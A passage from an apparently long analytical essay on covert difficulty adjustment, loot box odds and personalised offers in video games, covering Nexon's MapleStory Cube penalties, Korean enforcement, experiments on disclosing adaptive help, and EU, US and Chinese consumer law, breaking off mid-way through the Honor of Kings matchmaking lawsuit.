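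Papaya's false statements mattered most in court. The company argued that the Lanham Act imposes no general duty to disclose bots, and Cote replied that it had described its games falsely, not merely kept quiet. The judgment therefore offers little guidance on companies that use bots but make no claims about them. Laws requiring labels for AI could fill that gap.

PUBG's human-only modes let players avoid bots without giving up the game, but that choice is useful only to players who know there are bots to avoid. A Papaya customer who asked directly got a false answer, so a human-only mode would have done little for anyone who believed that every tournament was already human-only.

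The cases are harder to sort by whose interest the result served, because PUBG's makers gained from the extra play and a Papaya player who received a win after a losing streak got real money. They differ more clearly in what the win led to. In PUBG, it gave a beginner more time to practise, and Yang reports that such players moved up in skill. At Papaya, it encouraged the player to pay to enter another tournament, which the company could decide she would lose. PUBG players also kept playing even though they knew about the bots and could find them in the match records.

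## Odds and offers that change without notice

Papaya's customers thought they were paying to enter contests of skill. Other games sell chance openly, usually through loot boxes, which are purchased items with random contents. A $2 treasure chest might hold a rare sword or, far more often, a common hat. The seller sets the odds and can change them at any time, while each buyer sees only what she got.

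### How odds become a price

If every box has the same chance p of containing the item a player wants, and she keeps buying until she gets it, she will need 1 ÷ p boxes on average. That is 50 boxes at 2% and 100 at 1%, so this drop of one percentage point, which looks tiny on a screen, doubles the average cost.

| Chance per $2 box | Average number of boxes | Average cost | Buyers with nothing after 100 boxes |
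|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | $100 | 13% |
| 1% | 100 | $200 | 37% |
| 0.5% | 200 | $400 | 61% |
| 1%, with the item guaranteed in the 100th box | 63 | $127 | None |

A single buyer would struggle to notice the change. Even at odds of 2% per box, 36% of buyers have nothing after 50 boxes, so someone whose odds the company had secretly halved would probably just think she was unlucky.

Many games guarantee the item after a run of failures, as in the last row. With a 1% chance per box and a guarantee at box n, a player opens an average of (1 − 0.99^n) ÷ 0.01 boxes to get the item. If the company moved the guarantee from the 100th box to the 150th, the average would rise 23%, from 63 boxes to 78, although each ordinary box would still have its advertised 1% chance.

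The guarantee can matter more than the headline odds. *Gacha Game* (2022), an economic analysis of such sales, gives the example of *Genshin Impact*, where a box costs about $2 and has a 0.6% chance of containing the desired item. At those odds alone, the item would cost $333 on average. The game's other rules lower the expected payment to $125, the same as for a flat 1.6% chance. The analysis finds that sellers earn the most from a guarantee when buyers foresee that they will be tempted to keep buying, because it limits how much those buyers can lose. When buyers wrongly expect to stop soon, constant odds earn the seller more.

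A company can also change how a loss looks without changing the odds. Suppose the puzzle game has a prize wheel with 20 equal slices, one of them the jackpot. On a fair wheel, about 11% of losing spins would stop right beside the jackpot. If the software picks the prize first and then plays an animation to match, it can make 30% of losing spins stop there. Ana still wins one spin in 20, so a published table of odds would be accurate, but she would keep feeling that she had almost won. She can learn something about her play from a near miss on a puzzle level, but nothing from one on the wheel.

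### What a seller gains from false odds

The mobile game *Monster Taming* advertised a 1% chance of a rare item when the real chance was 0.0005%. A buyer who expected to need 100 boxes would have needed 200,000 on average. Players can easily catch a lie that large once they compare results, but *Loot Box Pricing and Design*, by Chen, Elmachtoub and colleagues, showed how a company could profit from a much smaller one. Two of the four researchers also worked on the matchmaking study that used Lichess records.

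Their model compares two kinds of box. A "unique" box always contains something the player does not yet own, while a "traditional" box may contain a useless duplicate. When a game has a very large number of items, unique boxes earn as much as any method of selling could, and traditional boxes earn only about 37% of that. The company can charge so much for a guarantee of no duplicates that buyers gain almost nothing overall. Traditional boxes are cheaper and leave their buyers with a net gain.

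The deception works with traditional boxes. Suppose a game has 1,000 costumes, each worth $1 to Ana on average, and charges 37 cents a box, the most profitable price in the model. Ana believes every costume is equally likely. She keeps buying until her chance of getting a new one falls to 37%, after about 1,000 boxes.

Now the company secretly makes half the costumes 20% more likely and the other half 20% less likely. After 1,000 boxes, Ana is missing about 375 costumes instead of 368. She thinks her next box has a 37.5% chance of containing a new costume, so she keeps buying. The real chance is 36%, because the costumes she lacks are mostly the ones the company made rarer. She is paying more for each box than it is worth to her.

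The paper puts the company's gain at 2.4% of sales, though its equation gives about 2.1%. Either figure is modest, but the company gets it without making or giving away anything. The company can also pick a different half of the costumes for each customer, so that an auditor who added up all the boxes sold would find that every costume had come up equally often. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that regulators may need records of each customer's purchases, not only totals.

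This calculation assumes that customers weigh every purchase rationally. It does not show that any company personalises odds in this way. The best-documented case of secretly changed odds was much cruder and lasted more than ten years.

### MapleStory's Cubes

*MapleStory* is an online role-playing game that the South Korean company Nexon released in 2003. In May 2010, Nexon began selling Cubes, which randomly replace the bonuses on a character's equipment. A Cube cost about 2,000 won (roughly $1.50), and a player who wanted a particular bonus might use a great many. According to Asia Business Daily's *Unfair Probability Items... Nexon Hit with 'Largest Ever' 11.6 Billion Won Fine*, Cubes came to account for 30% of the game's sales.

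The Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC), which enforces consumer law, announced its findings on Nexon's Cubes on January 3, 2024. According to the Korean broadcaster JIBS, every bonus was equally likely at launch, Nexon made the popular ones rarer from September 15, 2010, and it kept the chance of certain bonuses at zero from August 4, 2011 to March 4, 2021. For almost ten years, people could pay for Cubes in the hope of bonuses that could not appear.

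Nexon did not tell players about these changes. PocketGamer.biz's *Antitrust regulator hits Nexon Korea with record fine for deceptive practices* reports that the company issued a statement in August 2011 falsely denying them. Staff internally described the odds as "something users can discover through adventure". They were also told to "hold off on quick responses" to customers, on the grounds that a prompt answer would only make customers write back sooner.

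Players had tried for years to discover the odds by pooling the results of their paid upgrades (Park, Denoo and colleagues, 2023, *Learnings From The Case of Maple Refugees*). In February 2020, one player posted a chart of estimated odds for another upgrade system, Chu-op. Such tests work well for common results but cannot prove that something is impossible. If players pooled 3,000 attempts and never saw a particular bonus, they could conclude only that its chance was probably below 0.1%, and they might even value it more because it seemed so rare.

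On February 18, 2021, Nexon announced that all Chu-op bonuses would from then on have "the same probability", inadvertently revealing to players that some had been more likely than others. Within a day, some players had organised a protest. Because pandemic rules prevented crowds, they raised about $7,000 in an hour to hire trucks with electronic signs, which they sent to Nexon's headquarters and the National Assembly. Others pledged to spend nothing on the game.

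The KFTC found that some Cube bonuses could not appear during a period that ended on March 4. Nexon published its odds for the first time the next day. The figures revealed a hidden limit on a highly prized bonus for fighting boss monsters, which made players angrier.

What the KFTC found was covert steering, but the reported changes applied to everyone, so Nexon needed no player model to make them.

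### The fine, the refunds and an unfinished lawsuit

The KFTC fined Nexon 11.642 billion won (about $8.9 million) over *MapleStory* and *Bubble Fighter*, the largest fine it had ever imposed under South Korea's Electronic Commerce Act. Nexon had sold about 550 billion won of Cubes between 2010 and 2021, according to KED Global, so the fine was roughly 2% of those sales. Within a week, Nexon said it would stop selling Cubes and let players reset their bonuses with currency earned in the game, according to Asia Business Daily's *Over 10 Billion Won Fine Imposed*.

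One player had already sued for a refund of the 11 million won (about $7,900) he had spent on items. In November 2024 the Supreme Court upheld a ruling that Nexon must return 5% of it (about $394), the first decision of its kind, according to The Korea Times' *Supreme Court rules against Nexon in suit over deceptive practices* (2024).

Nexon agreed to pay far more in mediation than it was fined. The Korea Consumer Agency negotiated for about 5,800 players, and the company agreed to pay them roughly 21.9 billion won, a record for such a settlement, according to the legal guide Chambers' *Antitrust Litigation 2025* (2025). The fine and the settlement together equal about 6% of Cube sales.

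Nexon is still trying to have the fine cancelled. It argues that no law required it to publish odds at the time, so the KFTC is punishing it retroactively. The KFTC replies that luring customers by deception was already illegal (NewsTomato, *Ruling on Nexon's 11.6 Billion Won Fine Postponed to September*, 2026, in Korean).

The Seoul High Court has struggled with whether an omission can lure customers. According to Inven Global's *Nexon’s MapleStory Appeals Fine as Seoul High Court Resumes Hearing in April*, the court asked whether it would be simpler to treat the sales themselves as deceptive, without requiring proof that the omission drew customers in. It later postponed its judgment for a third time, then reopened the case and scheduled a hearing for October 28, 2026, according to *Nexon's Loot Box Suit Drags On* (Jeong, 2026, also in Korean).

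### False odds after MapleStory

The protests led to a South Korean law that has required companies to publish their odds since March 22, 2024. Since August 2025, the law has also allowed players who sue over false odds to receive up to three times their losses, and it has shifted the burden of proof towards the company, as the law firm Yoon & Yang explains in *Punitive Damages and Other Special Legal Provisions for Litigation* (2025).

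Besides Nexon, the KFTC sanctioned Gravity, the maker of *Ragnarok Online*, in April 2025 for giving false odds or concealing them from March 2017 until two days before the new law took effect. The fine for Gravity and a second company, Wemade, was 5 million won, or about $3,600, according to Asia Business Daily's *Up to 7 Years of Manipulating Probability-Based Items*.

Asia Business Daily's *KFTC Sanctions Krafton and Com2uS for Manipulating Probability-Based Item Drop Rates* reported that in June the Korea Fair Trade Commission fined Com2uS and Krafton, the company behind *PUBG*, 2.5 million won each for publishing false odds. Krafton was open about the bots in its game, so a company can be candid about one way it adjusts a game and still mislead players about another. In November, Asia Business Daily's *Fair Trade Commission* reported a larger fine, 158 million won, for Webzen's handling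 of the odds in *MU Archangel*.

Cog, the maker of *Grand Chase Classic*, sold a scroll that supposedly worked by chance. Each attempt actually added points, and the scroll could not succeed until the player had 3,840 of them. Digital Policy Alert's *Korea Fair Trade Commission imposed corrective order and a fine* adds that Cog at one time published success rates between 1.10% and 17.16%. The true chance was zero until the player reached the threshold and 100% after that. A buyer who knew this could have worked out the full cost before deciding whether to start.

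In January 2026, Nexon faced another controversy over odds in its new game *Maple Raising*. The company admitted that it had found a serious error and corrected it without telling players. This time it offered to refund everything they had bought since the launch on November 6, and a consumer group withdrew its complaint, according to Sports Kyunghyang's *Nexon offers ‘full refunds of all post-launch payments’ amid probability controversy* (2026). The new law probably made delay riskier, but Nexon could also have learned from its experience in 2021.

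### Offers chosen for one player

A company that predicts spending can use the same prediction to set a price. Suppose the puzzle company estimates a 30% chance that Ana would buy five extra moves at $1 and a 15% chance that she would buy them at $3. Its expected income is 30 cents at $1 and 45 cents at $3, so it shows her the $3 offer. It estimates a 20% chance that Omar would buy at $1 but only a 2% chance at $3, so it shows him the $1 offer. Neither sees the other's price. Ana's price is higher because the company predicts that she is more willing to pay, possibly because she often buys right after a defeat.

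Games can also time offers to what a player has just done. In *Lured by the "300% Effect"*, a Korean newspaper report by Heo (2026), a South Korean player described a series of pop-up offers. The first promised a "300% effect" for one hour only. After she bought it, the game showed her a "3000% effect" available only to buyers of the first, and she bought that as well. She would resolve to stop, then buy again with ten minutes left. She could see the countdown pressuring her, but when she made the first purchase she could not see that it would trigger the second offer. A game can do this using only a record of who has just paid, without an elaborate model of the player.

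In *Unfair play?* (2019), King and colleagues reviewed 13 patents for in-game purchasing systems and found methods that would track players' behaviour and adjust prices or offers to keep them spending. Like Activision's patent on matching players to sell them weapons, these patents do not show that any game uses the methods they describe.

A field experiment gives some reason to doubt that changing offers always raises revenue. Levitt, List and colleagues report in *Quantity discounts on a virtual good* (2016) that the maker of *Candy Crush Saga* randomly varied its bulk discounts for more than 14 million players, and revenue hardly changed. But the experiment measured the average response to randomly assigned discounts, whereas a company that personalises offers is trying to profit from differences between players.

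None of the Korean cases concerned prices or odds that a company had set for an individual customer based on its predictions about her. This may be because the practice is rare, or because it is hard to prove when a customer can show only the offers she received herself.

### Do published odds protect players?

China and Taiwan also require companies to publish odds by law. Elsewhere the duty usually comes from industry rules or app stores. South Korea relied on industry rules until 2024. Park and colleagues think Nexon clearly broke those rules by not publishing the Chu-op odds, but nobody took action. Yet the KFTC had fined Nexon in 2018 for giving players of another game a false impression of their odds. A company could reasonably have concluded that it was safer not to disclose odds than to describe them inaccurately.

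Audits by Leon Xiao, a legal researcher and one of Park's co-authors, suggest that a law works better than voluntary rules at getting games to publish their odds. In *Gaming the system* (2021), he and his colleagues found published odds for 95.6% of the popular Chinese iPhone games that contained loot boxes. A similar check in Britain, where Apple's rules applied but no law did, found odds for only 64% of such games. But the Chinese games often made players look for the odds, and only 5.5% displayed them automatically on the purchase screen.

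South Korea's results are worse than China's. Yoon & Yang's *GRAC Steps Up Enforcement Against Overseas Game Companies* (2026) reports that the country's game regulator found violations at 67% of overseas companies in 2024 and 72% in 2025. More than half the violations involved missing odds, while others were less serious, such as rounding to fewer than four decimal places. By June 2026, 12 games had lost access to the Korean market for failing to publish odds, and a new centre for players had received 609 complaints in three months, according to Moon's *Three Months After Launch* (2026, in Korean). Only 7.6% of game advertisements carry the required notice that a game sells random items, according to Han's *"Probability-based items" are only listed in 7.6% of game ads* (2025).

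Published odds can be accurate without including the chance of getting the item a buyer wants. *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (2025) documents that some games, including *Apex Legends* and the football game *EA Sports FC*, publish odds only for each tier of items. Suppose a pack has a 5% chance of containing a top-tier footballer, and the tier has 50 players. If all 50 are equally likely, the chance of getting the most popular player is 0.1%, and it takes 1,000 packs on average to get him. If the company has made him rarer than the rest, it takes more packs, but the published 5% is still correct.

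The South Korean regulator rejects odds given only by tier, and it also has rules for odds that change. If the odds follow a fixed rule, such as rising after ten failures, the company must publish the rule. If they depend on the individual user, the company must show that user's current odds. This comes closer than any average to exposing the trick with the 1,000 costumes, because Ana's screen would have to show which ones the company had made rarer for her. A company could still display false odds, so someone would have to compare them with the purchase records. The requirement also covers only odds, so Ana would not learn from it that Omar had seen a lower price.

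There is little evidence that published odds reduce spending. In *Opening Pandora's Loot Box* (2022), Xiao and two colleagues surveyed Chinese players. Of those who bought loot boxes, 84.6% had seen published odds, and 19.3% of that group said they had spent less as a result. But people are not very good at reporting what they would otherwise have spent, and the survey had no control group. Accurate odds may also reasonably lead a player to spend more, if she learns that an item is more likely than she feared.

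Publishing odds has so far helped regulators more than players. Once Krafton and Gravity had stated their odds, the KFTC could check them against the software and punish the companies for any discrepancies. *MapleStory* is the only case here in which publication may have changed players' behaviour on a large scale, because the published odds showed that some prizes were unobtainable. The company behind a rival game, *Lost Ark*, reported that the game's monthly users rose by 427% in March 2021, and Nexon's profit fell by 18% that year. But the boycott had begun before Nexon published any odds, and players of other Korean games were also protesting and leaving that spring.

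## Telling players: the case for secrecy, the experiments and the law

South Korean rules require a game whose odds depend on the individual buyer to show each buyer her current odds, but they don't require the maker to tell her how the game sets the difficulty of her levels. Many designers would like to keep it that way, and their reasons are better than outsiders tend to assume.

### Four things a company could disclose

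A company can tell players that its game adapts, what the game changes, what the changes are meant to achieve, or which changes a particular player received.

| What the company discloses | A notice in Ana's puzzle game |
|---|---|
| That the game adapts | "Levels adjust to you." |
| What it changes | "If you fail a level five times, you get two extra moves." |
| What it aims at | "We do this so that you keep playing." |
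| What it did to this player | "You had two extra moves on level 37." |

A company can make any of these disclosures without the others. *PUBG*'s developers announced that they were adding bots and gave a reason, but did not label the bots during matches. Electronic Arts' difficulty patent describes showing a player her profile without telling her that it helps set her difficulty.

*Hades* (2020), an action game in which players die repeatedly, discloses almost everything about its difficulty adjustment. Its optional "God Mode" reduces the damage a player takes by 20%, increases that reduction by two percentage points after each death, up to 80%, and displays the current figure. Players who switch it on therefore know how the game adapts and how much help they are getting. They buy *Hades* once and cannot buy extra lives, so its developers also have little to hide about why they offer the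 help.

### Why designers hide the help

In 2017 the game designer Jennifer Scheurle asked other designers on Twitter which tricks they had hidden from players, and the following year she gave a conference talk comparing good game design to a magic trick. Paul Hellquist replied with a trick from *BioShock*, a shooter he had worked on. When a hit would have taken the last of a player's health, the game made the player invulnerable for a second or two, so that more players had the thrill of barely escaping. Telling players on screen would have ended the thrill and helped nobody. On this view, people who buy such a game have asked for the illusion, as the audience at a magic show has.

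Players may even prefer a false number to a true one. Sid Meier, the designer of the *Civilization* strategy games, told the Game Developers Conference in 2010 that testers of *Civilization Revolution* felt cheated when they lost a battle at odds of three to one in their favour, although that should happen a quarter of the time. They also complained about losing twice in a row at two to one, which should happen about one time in nine. Meier's team changed the hidden calculation to match what players felt the odds meant. Nexon also gave its customers a false impression of their chances, but Meier's players won more often than the screen implied, and they paid nothing per battle.

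Open help can also humiliate players. *Metal Gear Solid V* offers a player who keeps dying a chicken-shaped hat that makes guards less likely to raise the alarm. The joke is affectionate, but many players would rather fail again than wear the hat. The problem gets worse when people play against each other. Bateman, Mandryk and colleagues argue in *Target Assistance for Subtly Balancing Competitive Play* (2011) that the usual ways of balancing a contest can be so obvious that they change the nature of the game.

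Designers also worry that players who know how a game adjusts its difficulty will exploit it. Suppose a hard level takes Ana five honest attempts of three minutes each, or 15 minutes. With two extra moves, she would need only two attempts. If she knows that five failures bring the extra moves, she can lose five rounds on purpose in half a minute each and finish in eight and a half minutes. That is faster, but losing on purpose is no fun. In a competitive shooter, a strong player who loses deliberately to get weaker opponents will also spoil the next match for a dozen beginners.

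But the exploit requires Ana to know the exact trigger. The notice "Levels adjust to you" would help her much less, and a statement of the company's purpose wouldn't help her at all. Activision published papers explaining how its matchmaker balances connection, waiting time and skill, so a large publisher evidently thought it could disclose a good deal without ruining its game.

### What secrecy costs the player

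The comparison with a magic show also supports the case against secrecy. The audience agrees to be fooled about the card, but not to let the magician's assistant search their coats. A *BioShock* player accepts that the game will stage a fictional gunfight to excite her. She hasn't agreed to let a company make a puzzle game harder because she is likely to buy extra moves, since she doesn't know about the commercial aim and so can't accept or refuse it. A clause in the terms of service saying that "gameplay may vary" would hardly change this.

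Players need to be able to recognise when a company's commercial interest affects them, even if, as a designer could answer, they already know that every commercial game, including a free one, has to earn money somehow. Shoppers know that a greengrocer wants to make a profit, and they still expect the scales to be accurate. A player who is offered five moves for a dollar knows that the offer is a sale, but she cannot see that the board before it was part of the sale.

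Hidden help also distorts what a player believes about her own skill, and she may act on that belief. Suppose a five-player tournament costs $5 to enter and pays the winner $20. If Ana has the same chance as everyone else, she wins 20% of the time and loses an average of $1 per entry. But if earlier arranged victories have convinced her that she wins 40% of the time, she will expect to gain $3 per entry, and the more carefully she reasons from her record, the more confident she will be. With less at stake, the same mistaken belief can lead a player to move up to a difficulty setting she can't handle and blame herself.

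*BioShock*'s trick probably does little damage of this kind, because few people make plans based on one narrow escape. The objection is stronger when help continues for weeks, when players compete for rank or money, or when the company withdraws the help just as it starts charging for a substitute.

Researchers who study the ethics of game AI have tended to treat a lack of transparency as the central problem. *The Ethics of AI in Games* (2023) draws on an earlier review of player modelling by Mikkelsen and colleagues, who identified concerns about monetisation, content management, dynamic adaptation and privacy. Most of these concerns arise because outsiders cannot inspect or audit the models, especially in industry. The paper treats the deliberate use of AI to exploit addiction and irresponsible spending as separate and more alarming. That distinction is sensible, because a company could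 explain its model fully and still use it to find people who can't stop buying.

One remedy in *The Ethics of AI in Games* is an "open player model", an idea from educational software. A module shows the player how the model behaves and what it predicts about her. Because the module is outside the main system, a company could in principle add it to an existing game fairly cheaply. Ana might open a page and read that the model predicts she will quit within a week and that the game has made her boards easier. She could then correct the model or opt out.

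The arguments for secrecy support hiding different things. The risk of exploitation is a reason to keep exact triggers private. Embarrassment and broken illusions are reasons not to tell Ana mid-level that she is getting help, though she could still look it up afterwards. None of these is a reason to hide what the system is for. The best argument for hiding the purpose is probably that players who learn it is commercial will suspect every hard level, including those that weren't made hard for profit. Some surely would, but players of games that keep the purpose secret are already suspicious, and some have sued.

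### What happens when players believe a game adapts

Experiments can test whether knowing about adaptation spoils it. In *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games*, Denisova and Cairns (2015) told people about an adaptive AI that did not exist. In their first experiment, 21 people played the survival game *Don't Starve* twice. Before one session they heard that the world was random, and before the other that an AI would adapt it to their skill. The world was random both times. In a second experiment, 40 new players each heard only one of the two descriptions. Denisova and Cairns found that people felt more immersed when they believed the AI was there.

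Denisova and another colleague later got a similar result with fake power-ups that had no effect on play. In *Player Experience and Deceptive Expectations of Difficulty Adaptation in Digital Games*, Denisova and Cairns (2019) summarise the earlier work as showing that adaptation improves players' experience and that just claiming a game adapts can improve it too. The first claim is more optimistic than the mixed results of other studies of adaptive difficulty warrant.

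This is awkward for anyone who thinks that players must not know. A general announcement seems to have made the game better, at least for a short session in which the announcement sounded like a promise of something good. It also means that a study comparing a secretly adaptive game with an openly adaptive one has to separate two effects, that of the adaptation and that of the announcement. The way to do this is to use four groups. The following enjoyment scores, out of ten, are invented:

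| | Told nothing | Told that levels adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boards | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| Adjusted boards | 6.5 | 6.9 |

Here, adjusting the boards adds 0.5 points when players don't know about it and 0.3 when they do. Disclosure therefore weakens the effect of the adjustment, but the players who enjoyed themselves most had adjusted boards and knew about them.

Alexander Baldwin, Daniel Johnson and Peta Wyeth studied players' awareness of the help that software gives the weaker player in games between people. Their early analysis suggested that the help evened out performance and challenge as intended, but that awareness of it could make it less effective. This supports the designers only on how well the help works. Evening out performance is a means to a better game, and players may still prefer to know about the help even if knowing makes it less effective.

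Ansgar Depping and colleagues studied enjoyment directly. They gave weaker players of a multiplayer shooter help with their aim, varied whether players knew about it, and reported that disclosure did not spoil the experience. Shooters are a hard test for openness because players care about their aim and someone else is watching the score.

### When help is visible to everyone

The best evidence for hiding help comes from a dance game in which Kathrin Gerling and colleagues had pairs of people compete under three methods of balancing. The explicit method, common in commercial games, lowered players' self-esteem and made them feel less connected to each other. Hidden balancing raised self-esteem and narrowed the gap in scores without changing who won. In a second study, one member of each pair used a wheelchair. Someone in that position might understandably not want the screen to show that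 she was getting easier treatment.

The three methods differed in how they helped as well as in how visible they were, so the study cannot isolate the effect of knowing about the help. It also concerned help that players could see while dancing beside their opponents. A sentence about the help in the menu, or a record of it that players could open at home, might have had no such effect.

The experiment by Bateman and colleagues comes closer to testing that alternative. It used a shooting gallery with three kinds of aiming help. An area cursor counts a hit if the target lies anywhere within a zone around the pointer, target gravity pulls the pointer towards the target, and a sticky target slows the pointer as it passes over. The first two significantly reduced the difference in scores, and the less skilled players had more fun when the help made them competitive. Bateman and colleagues report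 that after these players learned they had been helped, they still considered this kind of balancing good for playing in a group, even though being told what the software had done to them personally is supposed to be the most hurtful kind of disclosure.

A more recent result favours secrecy. For *Assistance in Games*, a student dissertation, Lusty (2026) built a three-dimensional platform game in versions with no help, invisible help and visible help. Invisible help always improved players' experience and their perception of their own skill, and it preserved their sense of challenge and autonomy. Skilled players responded similarly to having no help. Lusty treats the rise in perceived skill as a success, but critics of hidden help object to players rating themselves more highly after software has done part of the work.

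Players also care about who sets the difficulty. Research spanning two studies, the first with 40 players, compared choosing difficulty from a menu, choosing it through actions in the game and leaving it to the software. The method affected how much autonomy players felt but hardly affected their overall experience. Most said they preferred to choose for themselves, so a designer who looks only at ratings of the game may miss something players want.

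In competitive games, opponents also have a claim to know when a player is being helped. *How Can Assistance and Its Disclosure Promote Fairness in Inclusive Esports?* (Sako, Ikeda and colleagues, 2025) examines this issue in shooters where people with and without disabilities compete. Many people with upper-limb disabilities struggle with the fast, precise finger movements these games demand. A player who receives help with her aim may want privacy, while the person she beats may feel he was entitled to know about the help. No single notice will satisfy both, but they could agree on the rules beforehand.

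### Did covert help beat overt help?

Another well-known experiment is easy to mistake for proof that secrecy works. In *Designing Engaging Games Using Bayesian Optimization*, Khajah, Roads and colleagues paid people to try a game for several minutes, after which they could leave or keep playing unpaid. The researchers recorded how long participants stayed and how long participants expected others to play. The time they stayed is a better measure of engagement than most laboratories use, because those who kept playing gave up their own time.

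In the two games, players steered a path past obstacles. The researchers could vary three settings in each game. Two were visible, such as the distance between obstacles, and the third slightly corrected the player's path without drawing attention to it. There were far too many combinations to test them all. Bayesian optimisation tests a few, then estimates how engaging each untested combination would be and how uncertain that estimate is. It then tests whichever combination looks most promising or most informative, and repeats the process after each result.

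Khajah and colleagues found that the visible settings affected engagement only in combination with the subtle corrections. They suggested that players need to feel competent. A player knows the course is easier when the game moves the obstacles apart, but she credits her own skill when it nudges her path.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment compared two kinds of help, and no group received the small corrections along with a notice about them. Small corrections may be better help than wider gaps, in which case players might have liked them just as much had they been told. The study shows that help players do not notice can keep them playing, but it does not show whether the help would still work if they knew about it.

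The experiments cover three of the four disclosures. Denisova and Cairns announced that a game adapted, Depping and colleagues disclosed a particular kind of help, and Bateman and colleagues told players afterwards what help they had received. None of these researchers told players that a company had set their difficulty to keep them from leaving or to sell them something. Companies have most reason to fear that disclosure, but it is also the easiest to test. The puzzle company would only need to give two random groups the same boards and show one group the sentence "We make levels harder when we think you will buy extra moves."

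### European law

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Since February 2, 2025, the act has banned companies from using AI systems that deploy "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" and materially distort people's behaviour. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But a regulator must establish that the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads her to a decision she would not otherwise have taken, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

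The system in the experiment with 330,000 players used a fixed rule to give easier boards to people who had been playing little. It might fall outside the ban altogether, because the Act does not treat software as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote. A matchmaker built on a trained churn model would more probably count as AI, but a regulator would still struggle to describe a few extra cents per player as significant harm. Significant harm would be much easier to show if a system picked out someone playing at three in the morning and helped her lose a month's rent.

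A second ban covers AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to their age, disability or social or economic situation. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on both bans include examples about games. In one, a game analyses individual children's behaviour and gives them personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. In another, a player controls a game through headgear that reads brain activity, while AI secretly trains the player's brain to reveal information such as bank details. Ordinary difficulty adjustment for adults is very different from either example.

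The Act's transparency duties, which have applied since August 2, 2026, are narrow. If an AI system interacts directly with people, its provider must make sure they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty could cover an AI opponent that chats and passes for human. It would not cover software that picks Ana's board, because she does not interact with it as she would with a chatbot. Papaya's bots were scores assigned by an algorithm, so the duty might not cover them either.

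If a company uses AI to recognise people's emotions from biometric data, the Act also requires it to tell them. According to the Commission's guidelines, biometric data can include the way a person types. A company might therefore have to tell a player if its game inferred her frustration from the rhythm of her key presses, but it would not have to if the game inferred it from five failed levels.

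The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is older but probably matters more. It applies to any technology. Under the directive, a trader misleads consumers by omission if it does not identify the commercial intent of a practice, the intent is not already apparent, and the omission is likely to change a consumer's decision. The hard board before the offer of extra moves fits this description rather well. Under the Commission's 2021 guidance, such decisions include continuing to use a service, so a system that only prolonged play could also qualify. A company would have to disclose its aim, at least if the aim would matter to an average player. How a court would apply this to a puzzle level is uncertain, and companies would argue that everybody expects a game to encourage play.

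Separate EU rules require online traders to tell a buyer when they have personalised a price through automated decision-making. If the puzzle company asks Ana for $3 and Omar for $1 based on their predicted spending, it must tell Ana that her price is personalised, but it does not have to tell her what Omar pays.

Data protection law goes furthest in letting individuals find out how a company treated them. People in the EU can ask a company for the personal data it holds about them, which may well include a prediction of how likely they are to stop playing. If an automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, they can also ask for an explanation. In a February 2025 ruling on credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to show the information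 to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. Making a puzzle slightly harder would not be significant enough to trigger this duty, but rigging the result of a tournament played for money might be.

The Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with manipulative interfaces, addictive design, unfair personalisation and certain features of video games. It scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree on the act before it takes effect, so as of December 2026 it imposes no duty on game companies.

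### American law

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices in almost any industry. It considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choice. Advertising "levels that adjust to you" would be risky for a company that tuned its levels to sell extra moves, because the advertisement leaves out the reason for the adjustment.

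Silence is harder to punish as deception. In a 1984 case against International Harvester, whose tractors could spray hot fuel when somebody opened the tank, the FTC distinguished half-truths from a seller's complete silence. It found the company's silence about the danger unfair but not deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Players cannot avoid an adjustment they do not know about, so the second condition would often be easy to meet. The injury might also be substantial, since small losses to very many people can add up. The last condition would be harder to meet, because a company could produce figures showing that players won more and came back.

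The FTC's main cases against game companies have concerned practices other than hidden changes in difficulty. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed in 2022 to pay $245 million over button layouts and other designs that led people to make unintended purchases. In January 2025 the company behind *Genshin Impact* agreed to pay $20 million to settle charges that included misleading players about the odds and cost of prizes.

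Since November 2025, New York has required companies that use an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Like the European rule on prices, the requirement would cover Ana's $3 offer but not the board that made her want it.

Players who sue for themselves face the further obstacle of showing that they relied on what the company said. In August 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action by three people who said that a mobile game platform's deceptive advertising had led them to spend thousands of dollars. According to Mealey's *Judge Dismisses Class Suit Against Mobile Gaming Platform Citing Lack Of Reliance* (2026), they had failed to allege that they relied on the statements they complained about. A customer can say she read and believed a false advertisement, but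 the requirement fits covert steering badly, because the steering depends on players having nothing to read about it. Skillz did not have this problem when it sued Papaya, because Papaya had repeatedly denied using bots and Skillz was suing as a competitor.

### Chinese law and the Honor of Kings lawsuit

China's rules come closest to requiring a company to state its aim. Its regulations on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 1, 2022, require providers to tell users clearly that they use such algorithms and to publish the algorithms' basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms. Providers must also give users a convenient way to switch off personalised recommendations, and may not design models that lead people into addiction or excessive spending. The regulations cover algorithms that push content to users, rank items or allocate tasks, so they plainly apply to a shop that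 chooses offers for each player. It is less clear whether they apply to a matchmaker or a difficulty system.

Sun Qianhe, a lawyer from Qingdao, sued Tencent under a different law. Sun had played more than 5,500 matches of *Honor of Kings*, Tencent's team battle game, on one account. Sun's teammates seemed to become much worse after several wins and to improve after several losses. Sun suspected that Tencent was holding players' win rates near 50%, and asked for a full list of the factors in the company's matchmaking and an explanation of how it assigns players. A court in Shenzhen heard the case for nearly five hours in August 2025. Sheep Esports' *The loser queue exists* dates the filing to June 18, 2024, while Inven Global's *The Persistent '50% Win Rate' Conspiracy* puts it in the same month as the hearing.

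Sun relied on consumers' statutory right to know about what they buy. Tencent answered that its matchmaker was a trade secret and, according to the trade site WN Hub, that disclosing the details would only harm users. It also presented the records of three players, who had won 76.1% of 752 games, 71% of 2,398 and 81.6% of 472.
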